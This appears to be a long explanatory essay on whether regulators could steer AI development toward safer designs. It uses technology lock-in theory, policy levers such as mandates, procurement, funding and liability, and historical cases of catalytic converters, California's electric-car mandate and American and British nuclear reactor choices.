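# Whether regulators could steer AI development toward safer architectures

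## What it would mean for a state to choose among AI designs

A government concerned about AI safety can regulate what companies do with the systems they build. It can also try to influence which kinds of system they build. Some researchers and officials favour the second approach because they think certain AI designs are easier to inspect, control or check by mathematical proof. This is a form of variant selection, which is government action that favours one version of a technology over its rivals, whether deliberately or as a side effect.

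The case for a state choosing among AI designs assumes that there is more than one workable way to build AI and that the market could settle on the wrong one.

### Variants and lock-in

The first claim is usually true. In the 1890s steam engines, electric motors and petrol engines competed to power the new automobile, and by 1904 there were dozens of forms of steam car alone. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), uses this contest as an example but applies the word "variant" only to versions within one technology, such as the different makes of steam car. A wider definition is more useful for policy, one that counts as a variant any of several rival designs that serve the same purpose.

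Arthur wrote mainly about the second claim. Many technologies get better as more people use them, because engineers learn from machines in the field, suppliers make tools for the popular version, and workers train on it. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that each adoption raises the payoff to the next adopter. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reprints a small numerical example from Arthur's later work, part of which is shown below.

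| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they pick A. That choice makes A slightly better, so the second adopter picks A too, and so does everyone after. Once 100 people have adopted A, the next one gets 20 from it. If those 100 had adopted B instead, the next one would get 34. Each adopter picks the better option available at the time, but B never gets started. This is lock-in, the state in which an early lead makes a variant too hard to displace, even by a better one.

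With the same numbers, a government that wants B pays more if it delays. At the outset it must pay the first adopter 6 to switch, and the subsidy needed falls with each adoption because B improves. After 20 subsidised adopters, B matches A without a subsidy, and the total bill is 63. If the government waits until 100 people have chosen A, the first switch costs 16, about 54 adopters need a subsidy, and the bill comes to about 435. Arthur concluded more generally that small subsidies to a variant that has fallen behind achieve nothing, that large ones can drive out the leader, and that the best time to intervene is at the start. He also noted that the eventual payoff of an undeveloped technology is hard to know in advance, and that exploring many of them is expensive.

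Arthur's fuller model adds chance. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. While the two technologies stay close, each group buys its favourite and the lead wanders like a running tally of coin tosses. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, even the people who would naturally prefer the other one switch to it, and from then on the leader takes every sale. An observer who knew everybody's preferences still could not predict the winner. In Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of this work, he concluded that the resulting path need not be efficient and is hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies. For a regulator it follows that a variant's dominance is weak evidence that it was the best one available. (It is also no evidence that it was a bad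 one.)

Liebowitz and Margolis think economists have made far too much of this. The example works only if B starts worse and improves faster, if adopters cannot foresee how many others will follow, and if nobody owns B. An owner could sell B at a loss to early customers and recover the money later, since B creates more value in the end. They count a choice as a market failure only if someone could feasibly have improved on it, not if it merely looks regrettable in hindsight. They also reject the famous examples. August Dvorak himself supervised the US Navy study that found the Dvorak keyboard superior to the standard QWERTY layout, and the VHS video format overtook Beta despite Beta's two-year head start.

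This is a serious objection to lock-in stories, but it is weaker when applied to safety. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe depends on somebody profiting from the better variant. If the advantage of a safer AI system is that it is less likely to harm strangers, its customers have little reason to pay extra for that, and its owner cannot collect the full value. A safer design could therefore lose even in a market that selects the better keyboards and video recorders.

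### The design that leads now

In AI, "architecture" often means only the structure of the neural network, such as the number of its layers and how they connect. The European Union's AI Act follows this usage in *Annex XI*, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document "the architecture and number of parameters" in one entry, and training methods, key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for in another. The debate about safer architectures needs a broader sense that covers both entries. In this sense, an architecture is the basic design of an AI system: the network's structure, how developers train it and what they build it to do. Two systems with identical networks can differ greatly in how safe they are if one only predicts text and the other has been trained for months to complete tasks on a computer.

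Most leading AI systems are built in much the same way, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes in stages. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The network is usually a transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of the input. Developers first train it to predict text, using vast amounts of data and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the training procedure rewards good results and penalises bad ones. At this stage, many models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Finally, developers connect the model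 to tools such as a web browser so that it can work as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a leading model of 2026, was built this way, and OpenAI lists computer use and browsing among its main strengths. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood.

There are good reasons to suspect lock-in. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) traces part of the transformer's success to the chips that were available. Graphics processors are fast at large, regular, parallel calculations, which make up most of the transformer. This made it cheap to train, and the low cost attracted better tools and more investment, which made it cheaper still to work with. The paper concedes that this doesn't prove any alternative is better. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a similar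 loop in software, where companies that organise their programming around particular AI agents and platforms develop skills and working methods that favour them.

Money and staff matter at least as much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the current way of building AI has a "first mover advantage" over any newcomer. It cites estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Companies made those investments for one approach, and a change of approach could make the investments lose their value. The labour force has specialised too (Coursera's AI-related courses alone drew 6.8 million enrolments in 2023). The paper acknowledges that rising costs also increase the reward for finding something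 cheaper, but predicts that most investment will stay where it is.

This argument is stronger against some safer designs than others. The DeepMind researchers define the current paradigm very broadly, as large-scale computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. A model that only predicts and explains could still be a big network trained on the same chips by the same engineers, while a system that made little use of learning could reuse much less of the existing hardware and expertise. The difficulty of switching therefore probably varies a lot among the candidates.

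### Three meanings of "safer"

Proposals for safer architectures mostly concern three properties.

A system is interpretable if people can tell why it produces a given output, either because of how developers built it or because researchers have analysed it. Inspectors might then find a dangerous tendency before it causes harm.

A non-agentic system predicts or explains but has no goals that it acts to achieve. One example is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Supporters expect such a system to be easier to control because it would have no aims of its own to protect.

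A formally verified system comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the situations that somebody tried, the proof holds for every situation the specification covers. It does not guarantee anything the specification leaves out.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A huge network that only forecasts the weather is non-agentic and may be completely opaque. A proof that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed does not explain why the arm moved left.

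The properties can also conflict. Overseers can read a system's chains of thought, but developers obtain these partly through the same trial-and-error training that produces capable agents. A rule against that training, adopted to make systems less agentic, might also make them less readable. A pure predictor might be harder to follow than many of today's agents if it used recurrent depth, a design that passes internal states through the same layers repeatedly so that the system can do more reasoning without writing it out. A government that wanted to favour "safer architectures" would have to decide which kind of safety it wanted and what it would give up for it.

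### Four levers

Governments have four main ways to get developers to switch from one variant to another. These affect different parts of the developer's decision, and Arthur's table helps show how.

A mandate is a legal requirement that a product must meet before a company may sell or use it. It bans or penalizes a design regardless of that design's payoff. Mandates are the most direct way for a state to choose among designs, but a mistaken choice also does the most damage when it is mandated, because no company in the jurisdiction can lawfully choose differently.

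A government can attach conditions to its own purchasing, or procurement, but a developer can ignore them and lose the sale, so their influence depends on how much the developer needs the government as a customer. Procurement can also supply a new variant's early adopters, which moves technology B along its row until other buyers want it too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, suggests a related use, making compliance with security standards a condition of federal grants and contracts for AI developers, as the US Department of Defense already does with its cybersecurity certification programme.

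Research funding pays for work on a variant before anyone can sell it. In the table, it raises B's starting payoff of 4. Funding is politically easy because it forces nobody to do anything, but a company that can already earn 20 from A has no reason to care about a project that raises B's payoff from 4 to 8.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If a riskier variant adds a 1% chance of owing $1 billion, the company should treat it as $10 million more expensive. Under strict liability, the company owes the money whether or not it was careless. A liability rule need not mention any design, and it leaves the choice of variant to the developer, who normally knows most about it. Liability works badly when courts cannot trace the harm to its source, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

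A mandate or a purchasing condition can require a result and let the company choose the method, or it can prescribe the method. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calls the first a performance standard and the second a design standard. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* nearly rules out design standards for AI, arguing that machine learning is too varied for regulators ever to be able to tell firms how to design and train their systems. But a performance standard selects a design just as surely as a design standard does if only one design can achieve the required result.

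### Acting early and knowing enough

Steering technology towards safety is called differential technological development, an idea Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's later wording of the strategy, which is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, above all those that reduce threats to humanity's survival. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into something closer to a policy tool. It focuses on relative timing, so a government can gain safety by bringing a protective technology forward even if it cannot stop a dangerous one. The paper lists defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes among those worth advancing, and takes low-emission energy as its model. A safer AI architecture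 would be a substitute, since it is meant to do the same job at lower risk.

Sandbrink and colleagues point out that the approach requires someone to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and someone to be able to change when it arrives. They find both "sometimes viable". The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Arthur's numbers do not rule out acting that late, but they indicate what it would cost.

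Winter and Bullock doubt the first requirement, arguing that governments have been terrible at predicting technology. Among other examples, they cite a 1992 US law on home audio taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They add that regulation is path-dependent, so a government that commits early to the wrong approach may find it hard to abandon. They recommend that governments gather information and hire experts now, but hold off on substantive rules until the need is clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma": early action risks being ineffective or harmful, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

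Together, these arguments imply that steering is easiest at the start, when the knowledge problem (a regulator's lack of the dispersed and changing information it would need to choose well) is at its worst. Whether there is a later period when a state knows enough and steering is still practical is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one policy tool to another.

Eight cases bear on whether regulators could steer AI development toward safer architectures. Three are historical, old enough to see how they turned out. American rules on car emissions set limits that no car on the market could meet. In nuclear power, a state selected a reactor design largely by accident. Cowan (1990) attributes the dominance of light-water reactors mainly to the US Navy, which adopted and developed them early for submarines. The Pentagon's software requirements are the closest to AI in subject,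 since they prescribed a programming language and, for some systems, mathematical proof.

The other five cases are AI proposals and programmes. They cover purchasing rules and mandates for interpretable systems, rules to keep AI reasoning readable, public money for non-agentic AI and for mathematical guarantees, and the combination of liability and design limits in the proposed US SAFE AI Act. Together they cover all four levers and all three kinds of safer design. Most are too recent to have changed what companies build, so the evidence about outcomes comes mainly from the older cases. Because the eight cases are not a random sample, they can show how steering succeeds or fails but not how often it succeeds.

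## The catalytic converter and California's electric car mandate

Technology forcing means setting a legal requirement that no product on the market yet meets, so that industry must invent one that does. Its best-known success is the American law that put catalytic converters on cars. A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system with a thin coating of platinum and related metals that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. No new car in the 1974 model year had one, and by 1980 practically every new car in the United States did. In 1990 California tried to force carmakers to sell electric cars, but retreated within six years.

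### A limit no car on sale could meet

*Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, traces the catalytic converter to the carmakers' own research. In 1957 an industry task group reported that catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, the pollutants from unburnt fuel that help form smog. The group also warned readers not to expect catalysts on cars soon.

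California then learned that such warnings could be unreliable. A 1963 state law allowed it to require exhaust controls a year after it had certified that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from outside chemical and parts companies. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices for the 1966 model year. These mostly adjusted the fuel mixture and spark timing, and none was a catalyst.

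By 1970 Congress had lost patience with carmakers, and the Justice Department had already sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls. The Clean Air Act Amendments of December 1970 required 90% cuts in three pollutants within about five years and let the industry choose how to achieve them. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that this meant asking companies to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) lists the limits and the dates they eventually took effect.

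| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | In force from 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Loosened to 1.0, in force from 1981 |

The law allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the limits by a year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was not available. A longer delay required another act of Congress.

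### The fight over what was possible

Five companies asked for the extra year in 1972, and the EPA had little independent knowledge with which to judge their requests. The settlement of the conspiracy suit had barred the carmakers from sharing their research on emission controls. This left an information vacuum, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*. The agency held public hearings and subpoenaed test data from other carmakers and from the companies that made catalysts.

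The EPA had results from 500 test cars. Only one met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the law required cars to comply. The EPA still refused the extension because it predicted the companies could comply by 1975. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester sued.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) examined the prediction step by step. The EPA had multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. For Ford it used average factors of about 0.8, which implied that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would pass easily with the EPA's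 factor (0.24 grams) and fail badly with the Academy's (0.75 grams). General Motors had barely tested the type of catalyst the EPA thought best, so the agency took the emissions of General Motors engines without a converter and assumed the catalyst would reduce them as much as it reduced Ford's.

The court sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973, largely because it thought wrongly refusing the companies an extra year would do more damage than wrongly granting it. An extra year would add little pollution, since 1974 cars already emitted far less than uncontrolled ones. An EPA official had argued that refusal was the safer mistake, because the agency could always relax the limits later. Leventhal replied that relaxing them late would punish whichever company had worked hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead, and if it had already retooled for cars that cost more and drove worse, the change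 would help its slower rivals. The law also let the government stop the companies from selling cars, but Leventhal thought this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised" because about one American job in seven depended on car production.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but wrote that he did not know enough to say whether the EPA's statistics were valid. He wanted courts to insist on a fair procedure and not judge the engineering themselves. The original limits never applied to 1975 cars, so the dispute over whether the whole industry could have met them on time was never settled.

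### Catalysts arrive despite the delay

The EPA granted the extension in April 1973 but set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, roughly half of what it allowed in 1974. It set stricter limits for California. Dexter reports that the agency chose levels that would strongly encourage catalysts.

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors undercut them by testifying that its converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. With a converter cleaning the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. General Motors also had reasons of its own to want the rule. One observer put its spending on converters at about $215 million, and its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy among American producers. Congress kept the interim limits.

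General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75%, Ford to 70% and American Motors to about a third. The share of new cars with converters rose from zero to more than 80% in a single model year, according to the National Research Council. The converters added about $110 to the price of a car.

Catalytic converters would have been useless without a change in the fuel, because refiners added lead to petrol to raise its octane rating, and lead ruins catalysts. No carmaker could fix this alone, and petrol stations had little reason to stock unleaded petrol for cars that did not exist yet. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule meant to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

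Nitrogen oxides took longer to control. The 1975 converters worked by adding oxygen to hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but cleaning up nitrogen oxides requires removing oxygen. A "three-way" catalyst can do both at once, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel, by weight. Nitrogen oxides get through if there is too much air, and the other two pollutants do if there is too little. Keeping to this narrow range required an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and an electronic control that constantly corrected the mixture. In early 1975 a General Motors vice-president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility".

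In June 1976 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution agency, published test results for four Volvos with three-way catalysts. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, their emissions averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, well within the limits that American carmakers were calling impossible. They also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states. Critics objected that California's test was easier than the EPA's, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles and that nobody had shown the system working on a six-cylinder engine. In 1977 Congress compromised by delaying the limits again and loosening the one for nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile. The weakened limit was still enough to bring three-way catalysts into general use in 1981. Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026)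 says today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970.

### How far the state chose the converter

The limits formally applied only to what came out of the exhaust pipe, which left the choice of technology open, and several designs were competing. A National Academies report on the 1976 model year compared five, including diesel and rotary engines. The catalytic converter's most serious rival was a Honda engine that ignited a small fuel-rich pocket of gas, which then ignited a leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. In December 1972 the EPA certified that this engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and both Ford and Chrysler bought licences to make it.

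In practice, several government decisions favoured the converter. The EPA had the fuel supply changed to suit it and set the interim limits with it in mind. The limit on nitrogen oxides also hindered the main alternatives. High combustion temperatures make an engine efficient but also produce these gases, so Honda's engine and a "lean-burn" engine that Chrysler was developing both struggled to meet the strictest versions of the limit. Chrysler cut its planned output of lean-burn cars for 1976 from 200,000 to 65,000, and some industry observers blamed the regulations.

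The deadline also mattered, because four or five years was long enough to add a catalytic converter to a car but probably too short to replace the engine across a whole industry. Congress had hoped the law would push companies to study new kinds of engine. But the companies had billions of dollars invested in the existing one, a clear case of lock-in, and Leventhal noted that most of their work went into devices to clean its exhaust.

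The emission limits therefore worked partly as a design standard, because of what they measured, how strict they were and how soon they applied. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, note that a performance standard can have the same effect when regulators base it on a particular prototype. The advantage of leaving the method open was that Congress needed to know only which emissions it wanted to reduce, not how a three-way catalyst worked or whether anyone would build one.

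### Why the forcing worked

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares catalytic converters with airbags, which the Department of Transportation tried to force on the same carmakers at almost the same time. Airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave argue that airbags were no more complex or costly to adopt, and that politics and procedure explain the different outcomes. The road safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had reason to keep lobbying it. The EPA could grant only a one-year delay, after which they had to persuade Congress. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation ignores how carmakers and suppliers had to work together to develop the technology. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but who has the power to grant a delay seems important on either account.

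The penalty was less threatening than it looked. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, suggested that Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that regulators would enforce the act, according to the summary by Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008) in *Regulator credibility*. Chrysler's doubt was reasonable, given what the court wrote about closing down the industry. But Chrysler could not count on its competitors failing too. Once General Motors had said that its converters were ready and Honda had passed the test, it was much harder to argue that the whole industry needed saving. The threat was probably credible because some companies could comply, so regulators could plausibly punish those that could not.

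Outside suppliers helped because they had a nearly finished device, an early form of which California had certified six years before the federal law. They also stood to profit from strict limits, which gave them a reason to contradict their customers, the carmakers. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, announced in 1972 that it had run a converter for the full 50,000 miles within the 1975 limits. Ford replied that the test had used specially clean fuel and oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. Engelhard officials said that Chrysler dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, while Chrysler said the reason was cost. Engelhard was no more neutral than Ford, but the EPA at least heard from engineers on both sides.

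Compliance was also easy to check, because a laboratory could run a car through a fixed driving cycle and measure its emissions. Such a test works only if the car behaves the same way on the road. In 2015, CARB discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the test and reduced emissions only during it.

Finally, no large carmaker could afford to abandon the American market, and the rules applied to imports as well. Volvo and Saab, which were losing American sales because of high Swedish wages and a strong currency, used the three-way converter to defend their position. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that the converter could be mass-produced, and Congress might have weakened the limits further. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell analysed patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998 and found that the regulations stimulated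 invention and that American firms became more inventive relative to their foreign rivals. This is good evidence that the limits produced research, although a Swedish company was the first to sell the three-way system. European governments took less risk by requiring new emission controls only after they had succeeded in the United States.

*When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation* (Hart, 2018) reviews the wider literature and lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely. They include most of those above, along with firms that have money to spare for research and regulators who understand the industry. Hart found no condition or combination that guarantees success. His main example of overreach is California's electric car rule.

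### California's electric car quota

CARB adopted the zero-emission vehicle mandate in September 1990. Under the original terms, which CARB's *Resolution 96-12* restates, 2% of the vehicles that large carmakers delivered for sale in California had to have no exhaust emissions from the 1998 model year, rising to 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The rule did not specify a technology, but at the time it effectively meant battery cars, as Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) points out.

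Electric cars were much harder to force than converters. Companies could not reach zero emissions by improving the petrol engine or adding a device to it. Batteries were also much further from meeting ordinary drivers' needs than catalysts had been in 1970. And while converters went into cars that people already wanted to buy, electric cars had to win over customers, so a company could deliver its full quota to showrooms and still be left with unsold cars.

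In March 1996, CARB suspended the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% requirement for 2003, according to its announcement, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*. In exchange, seven carmakers signed a binding agreement to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on California's roads from 1998. The state then had about 1,200 registered electric cars, and CARB promised more than 800,000 by 2010.

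CARB also relaxed the 10% requirement. In 1998 it let carmakers meet up to six of the ten percentage points with very clean cars that still had some emissions. It upheld the mandate after a review in 2000, but admitted in *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* that it had worries about the supply of cars, the demand for them and their cost. In 2001 it changed the rule again, requiring carmakers to produce between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles starting in 2003.

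Electric cars caught on later than CARB had planned. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) records that cumulative sales of zero-emission vehicles in the state passed 500,000 in 2018 and 1.5 million in 2023. By the third quarter of 2025 they made up 29.1% of new car purchases, according to the Daily Bruin (2025). In 2022 CARB set a new target of 100% by 2035, but the standards became optional in 2025 after the federal government took action against the waivers that let California set its own rules.

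People still disagree about what the original mandate achieved. Hart says that CARB had to scale it back because carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price, and that it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first* (2022), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, blames the failure on industry opposition and officials who lost their nerve. Cogan (2022), in *History Proves the Value of California's ZEV Mandate*, argues that momentum from those early years led to today's electric cars.

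Hart is right about the original timetable. CARB's promise of 800,000 cars by 2010 was off by most of a decade. He slightly overstates how little development followed, since General Motors began leasing its EV1 in 1996 and Honda its EV Plus in 1997. Cogan's claim is harder to test because, by the time sales took off, California had been offering buyers rebates for years, the federal government had added its own incentives, and Tesla had shown that people would want an electric car for its style and performance. The mandate may well have kept engineers working on electric cars in the meantime, but its effect can't be separated from these other factors using the sales figures.

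The way CARB retreated probably made things worse. When the EPA gave carmakers an extra year in 1973, the interim limits were still strict enough that most cars needed a catalyst, so companies that had invested in catalysts had a market for them. CARB removed its quotas for five years and replaced them with a small demonstration programme. This left any company that had invested heavily in batteries in much the position that Leventhal had feared for Ford. CARB's board could also change the rule by a vote, so carmakers had good reason to keep asking for changes. In return for CARB's retreat, the seven companies agreed to sell cleaner petrol cars across the whole country from 2001, three years before the EPA could have required it. These cars would be about 60% less polluting than any then on sale in other states.

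## How the United States and Britain chose their nuclear reactors

Congress left carmakers to work out how to meet its emission limits, but the governments that shaped nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s backed particular reactor designs before anyone knew how well they would work in full-size power stations. The United States did this largely by accident, through its navy, while Britain held a formal competition and announced a winner.

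### How the designs differ

A nuclear reactor gets its heat from splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and keep a chain reaction going. The neutrons come out too fast to do this efficiently, so nearly all power reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. Reactors also need a coolant to carry the heat away.

Ordinary water can serve as both moderator and coolant. But it absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, which has more than the natural 0.7% of the isotope that splits easily. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons and lets a reactor run on natural uranium, but it is expensive to make. Graphite also works well as a moderator, but it is solid, so the reactor needs a separate coolant. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a history by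 the physicist Richard Jones, describes the main combinations of moderator and coolant.

| Design | Coolant | Moderator | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water (pressurised or boiling) | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium |
| Gas-cooled (Britain's Magnox and its successor, the AGR) | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium in Magnox, slightly enriched in the AGR |
| Heavy-water (Canada's CANDU) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium |
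| Soviet RBMK | Ordinary water | Graphite | Slightly enriched uranium |

These designs behave differently when cooling fails. Stopping the chain reaction is usually easy, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power. A light-water reactor's small core heats up quickly once the water stops flowing. Fuel melted in this way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. At Fukushima in 2011, the fuel's metal casing also reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded.

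A gas-cooled core is larger for the same power and contains a lot of graphite, which absorbs heat and gives operators more time to respond. However, hot fuel and graphite can burn if air reaches them, and in 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, an air-cooled British military reactor. In a CANDU, a separate tank of cooler heavy water surrounds the fuel channels and can absorb some of the heat, but the chain reaction speeds up if the coolant boils, so the reactor must be able to shut down fast. The RBMK at Chernobyl had a much more dangerous form of the same tendency. Safety depends on how a reactor's parts work together, so nobody could rank these designs by coolant or moderator alone.

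### From submarines to power stations

The economist Robin Cowan argues that light water won because it had a large head start when the market for civilian nuclear power opened. That head start came from the US Navy's submarine reactor project. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the project, wanted an engine that needed no oxygen, so that a submarine could stay underwater for months. His team brought two designs into use, one cooled by pressurised water and the other by liquid sodium, and the navy came to regard the water-cooled one as more reliable. Its small core was a great advantage in a submarine, and its need for enriched uranium hardly mattered because the military already had plenty. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955.

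In 1953 President Eisenhower promised to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the quickest way to keep the promise was to build on the navy's work. The Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania opened in 1957 with what was essentially a naval reactor on land. It made no economic sense as a source of electricity, according to Soft Machines, but it established Westinghouse as a supplier of civilian reactors.

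Public money then helped to create a market. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) credits a government demonstration programme with bringing together experimental designs, manufacturers and electricity companies. Patterson, a critic of the nuclear industry, reports in the history *Going Critical* (1985) that the programme tried many other designs and that most had little to offer. Only the pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors lasted, and both originated in ship engines.

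In 1963 Westinghouse and General Electric began offering complete plants at a fixed price, which turned out to be less than the plants cost them to build. That December, General Electric sold a boiling-water reactor for Oyster Creek in New Jersey without any government subsidy, and the world took the sale as proof that nuclear power could now compete with coal. Patterson cites a newspaper estimate that the manufacturers' losses had reached about $2 billion by 1976.

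Two rich companies did sell to early customers at a loss, which Liebowitz and Margolis describe as a remedy for lock-in, but they did it for the technology that was already ahead. They may have been right about its prospects. However, they had also gained the most from the government's earlier spending, and no rival design had owners who could afford to risk $2 billion.

Exports extended light water's lead. Under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, the United States offered loans and fuel guarantees for American reactor types in Europe. Westinghouse was soon selling reactors to Belgium and France. Cowan concludes that light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market. Because of increasing returns, each order made it harder to displace.

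### Would another reactor have been better?

Cowan also starts from the view that light water is inferior to its rivals. This is plausible, because Rickover needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine. A power station on land has plenty of room, and a compact core is one reason light-water fuel overheats so quickly. But light water could still be a good design for power stations, and the navy had also gained years of practical experience with it.

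The accident record is too short to show whether AGRs are safer than light-water reactors. By a rough count, commercial light-water reactors have run for about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and have had two major meltdown accidents, or one per 7,500 reactor-years. Britain's 14 AGRs have run for fewer than 600 reactor-years and have had none. If they were exactly as dangerous as light-water reactors, they would still have a 92% chance of running for 600 reactor-years without such an accident. Their clean record is therefore almost no evidence that they are safer, and ministers choosing a reactor in the 1960s had far less operating data than this.

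Engineers can also estimate risk by working out what would happen if each part of a plant failed. But this requires a detailed design, and companies seldom pay for one unless they expect to build the plant. Experts who had the details could still disagree. Sir Alan Cottrell, the British government's chief scientific adviser from 1971 to 1974, opposed pressurised-water reactors on safety grounds, and in 1977 no existing version met British safety standards. Britain later decided to build one anyway, at Sizewell in Suffolk, and it started up in 1995.

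Increasing returns make costs just as hard to compare. If light-water reactors were cheaper in 1975, that was partly because more of them had been ordered. The figures cannot show what a heavy-water or gas-cooled reactor would have cost after the same number of orders.

Cowan makes a good case that the contest was lopsided, but a weaker one that the wrong design won. Light water's rivals did get some trial, since Canada turned heavy-water reactors into a commercial product and Britain spent decades building gas-cooled ones. Neither design did well enough that most other countries wanted to copy it. This is weak evidence against the idea that light water was a bad choice, although both countries had fewer orders to learn from than the Americans did.

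### Britain picks its own design

Britain's preference for gas cooling had a military origin too. After the war, Britain needed plutonium for bombs and had no plant for enriching uranium, so its engineers built reactors that ran on natural uranium with graphite as the moderator. The Magnox power stations grew out of this work. Their electricity cost about twice as much as electricity from coal, according to *They Meant Well* (Myddelton, 2007), a history of failed British government projects.

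The advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) was supposed to fix this by running hotter, which would turn more of its heat into electricity. The Atomic Energy Authority (AEA), the state body that designed it, had a pilot plant of about 30 megawatts working well by 1963. The next year the government told the Central Electricity Generating Board, the nationalised power company for England and Wales, to invite bids for a new station, Dungeness B. The board could accept an American design and was meant to decide on purely commercial grounds, but it assessed the bids jointly with the AEA, which had designed one of the reactors on offer.

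On 25 May 1965, Fred Lee, the Minister of Power, announced that the AGR had won. He told Parliament that "we have hit the jackpot with this" (Hansard, 1965). The board's published appraisal put the cost of electricity at 0.457 old pence per kilowatt-hour from the AGR and 0.489 from the best American alternative, a General Electric boiling-water reactor.

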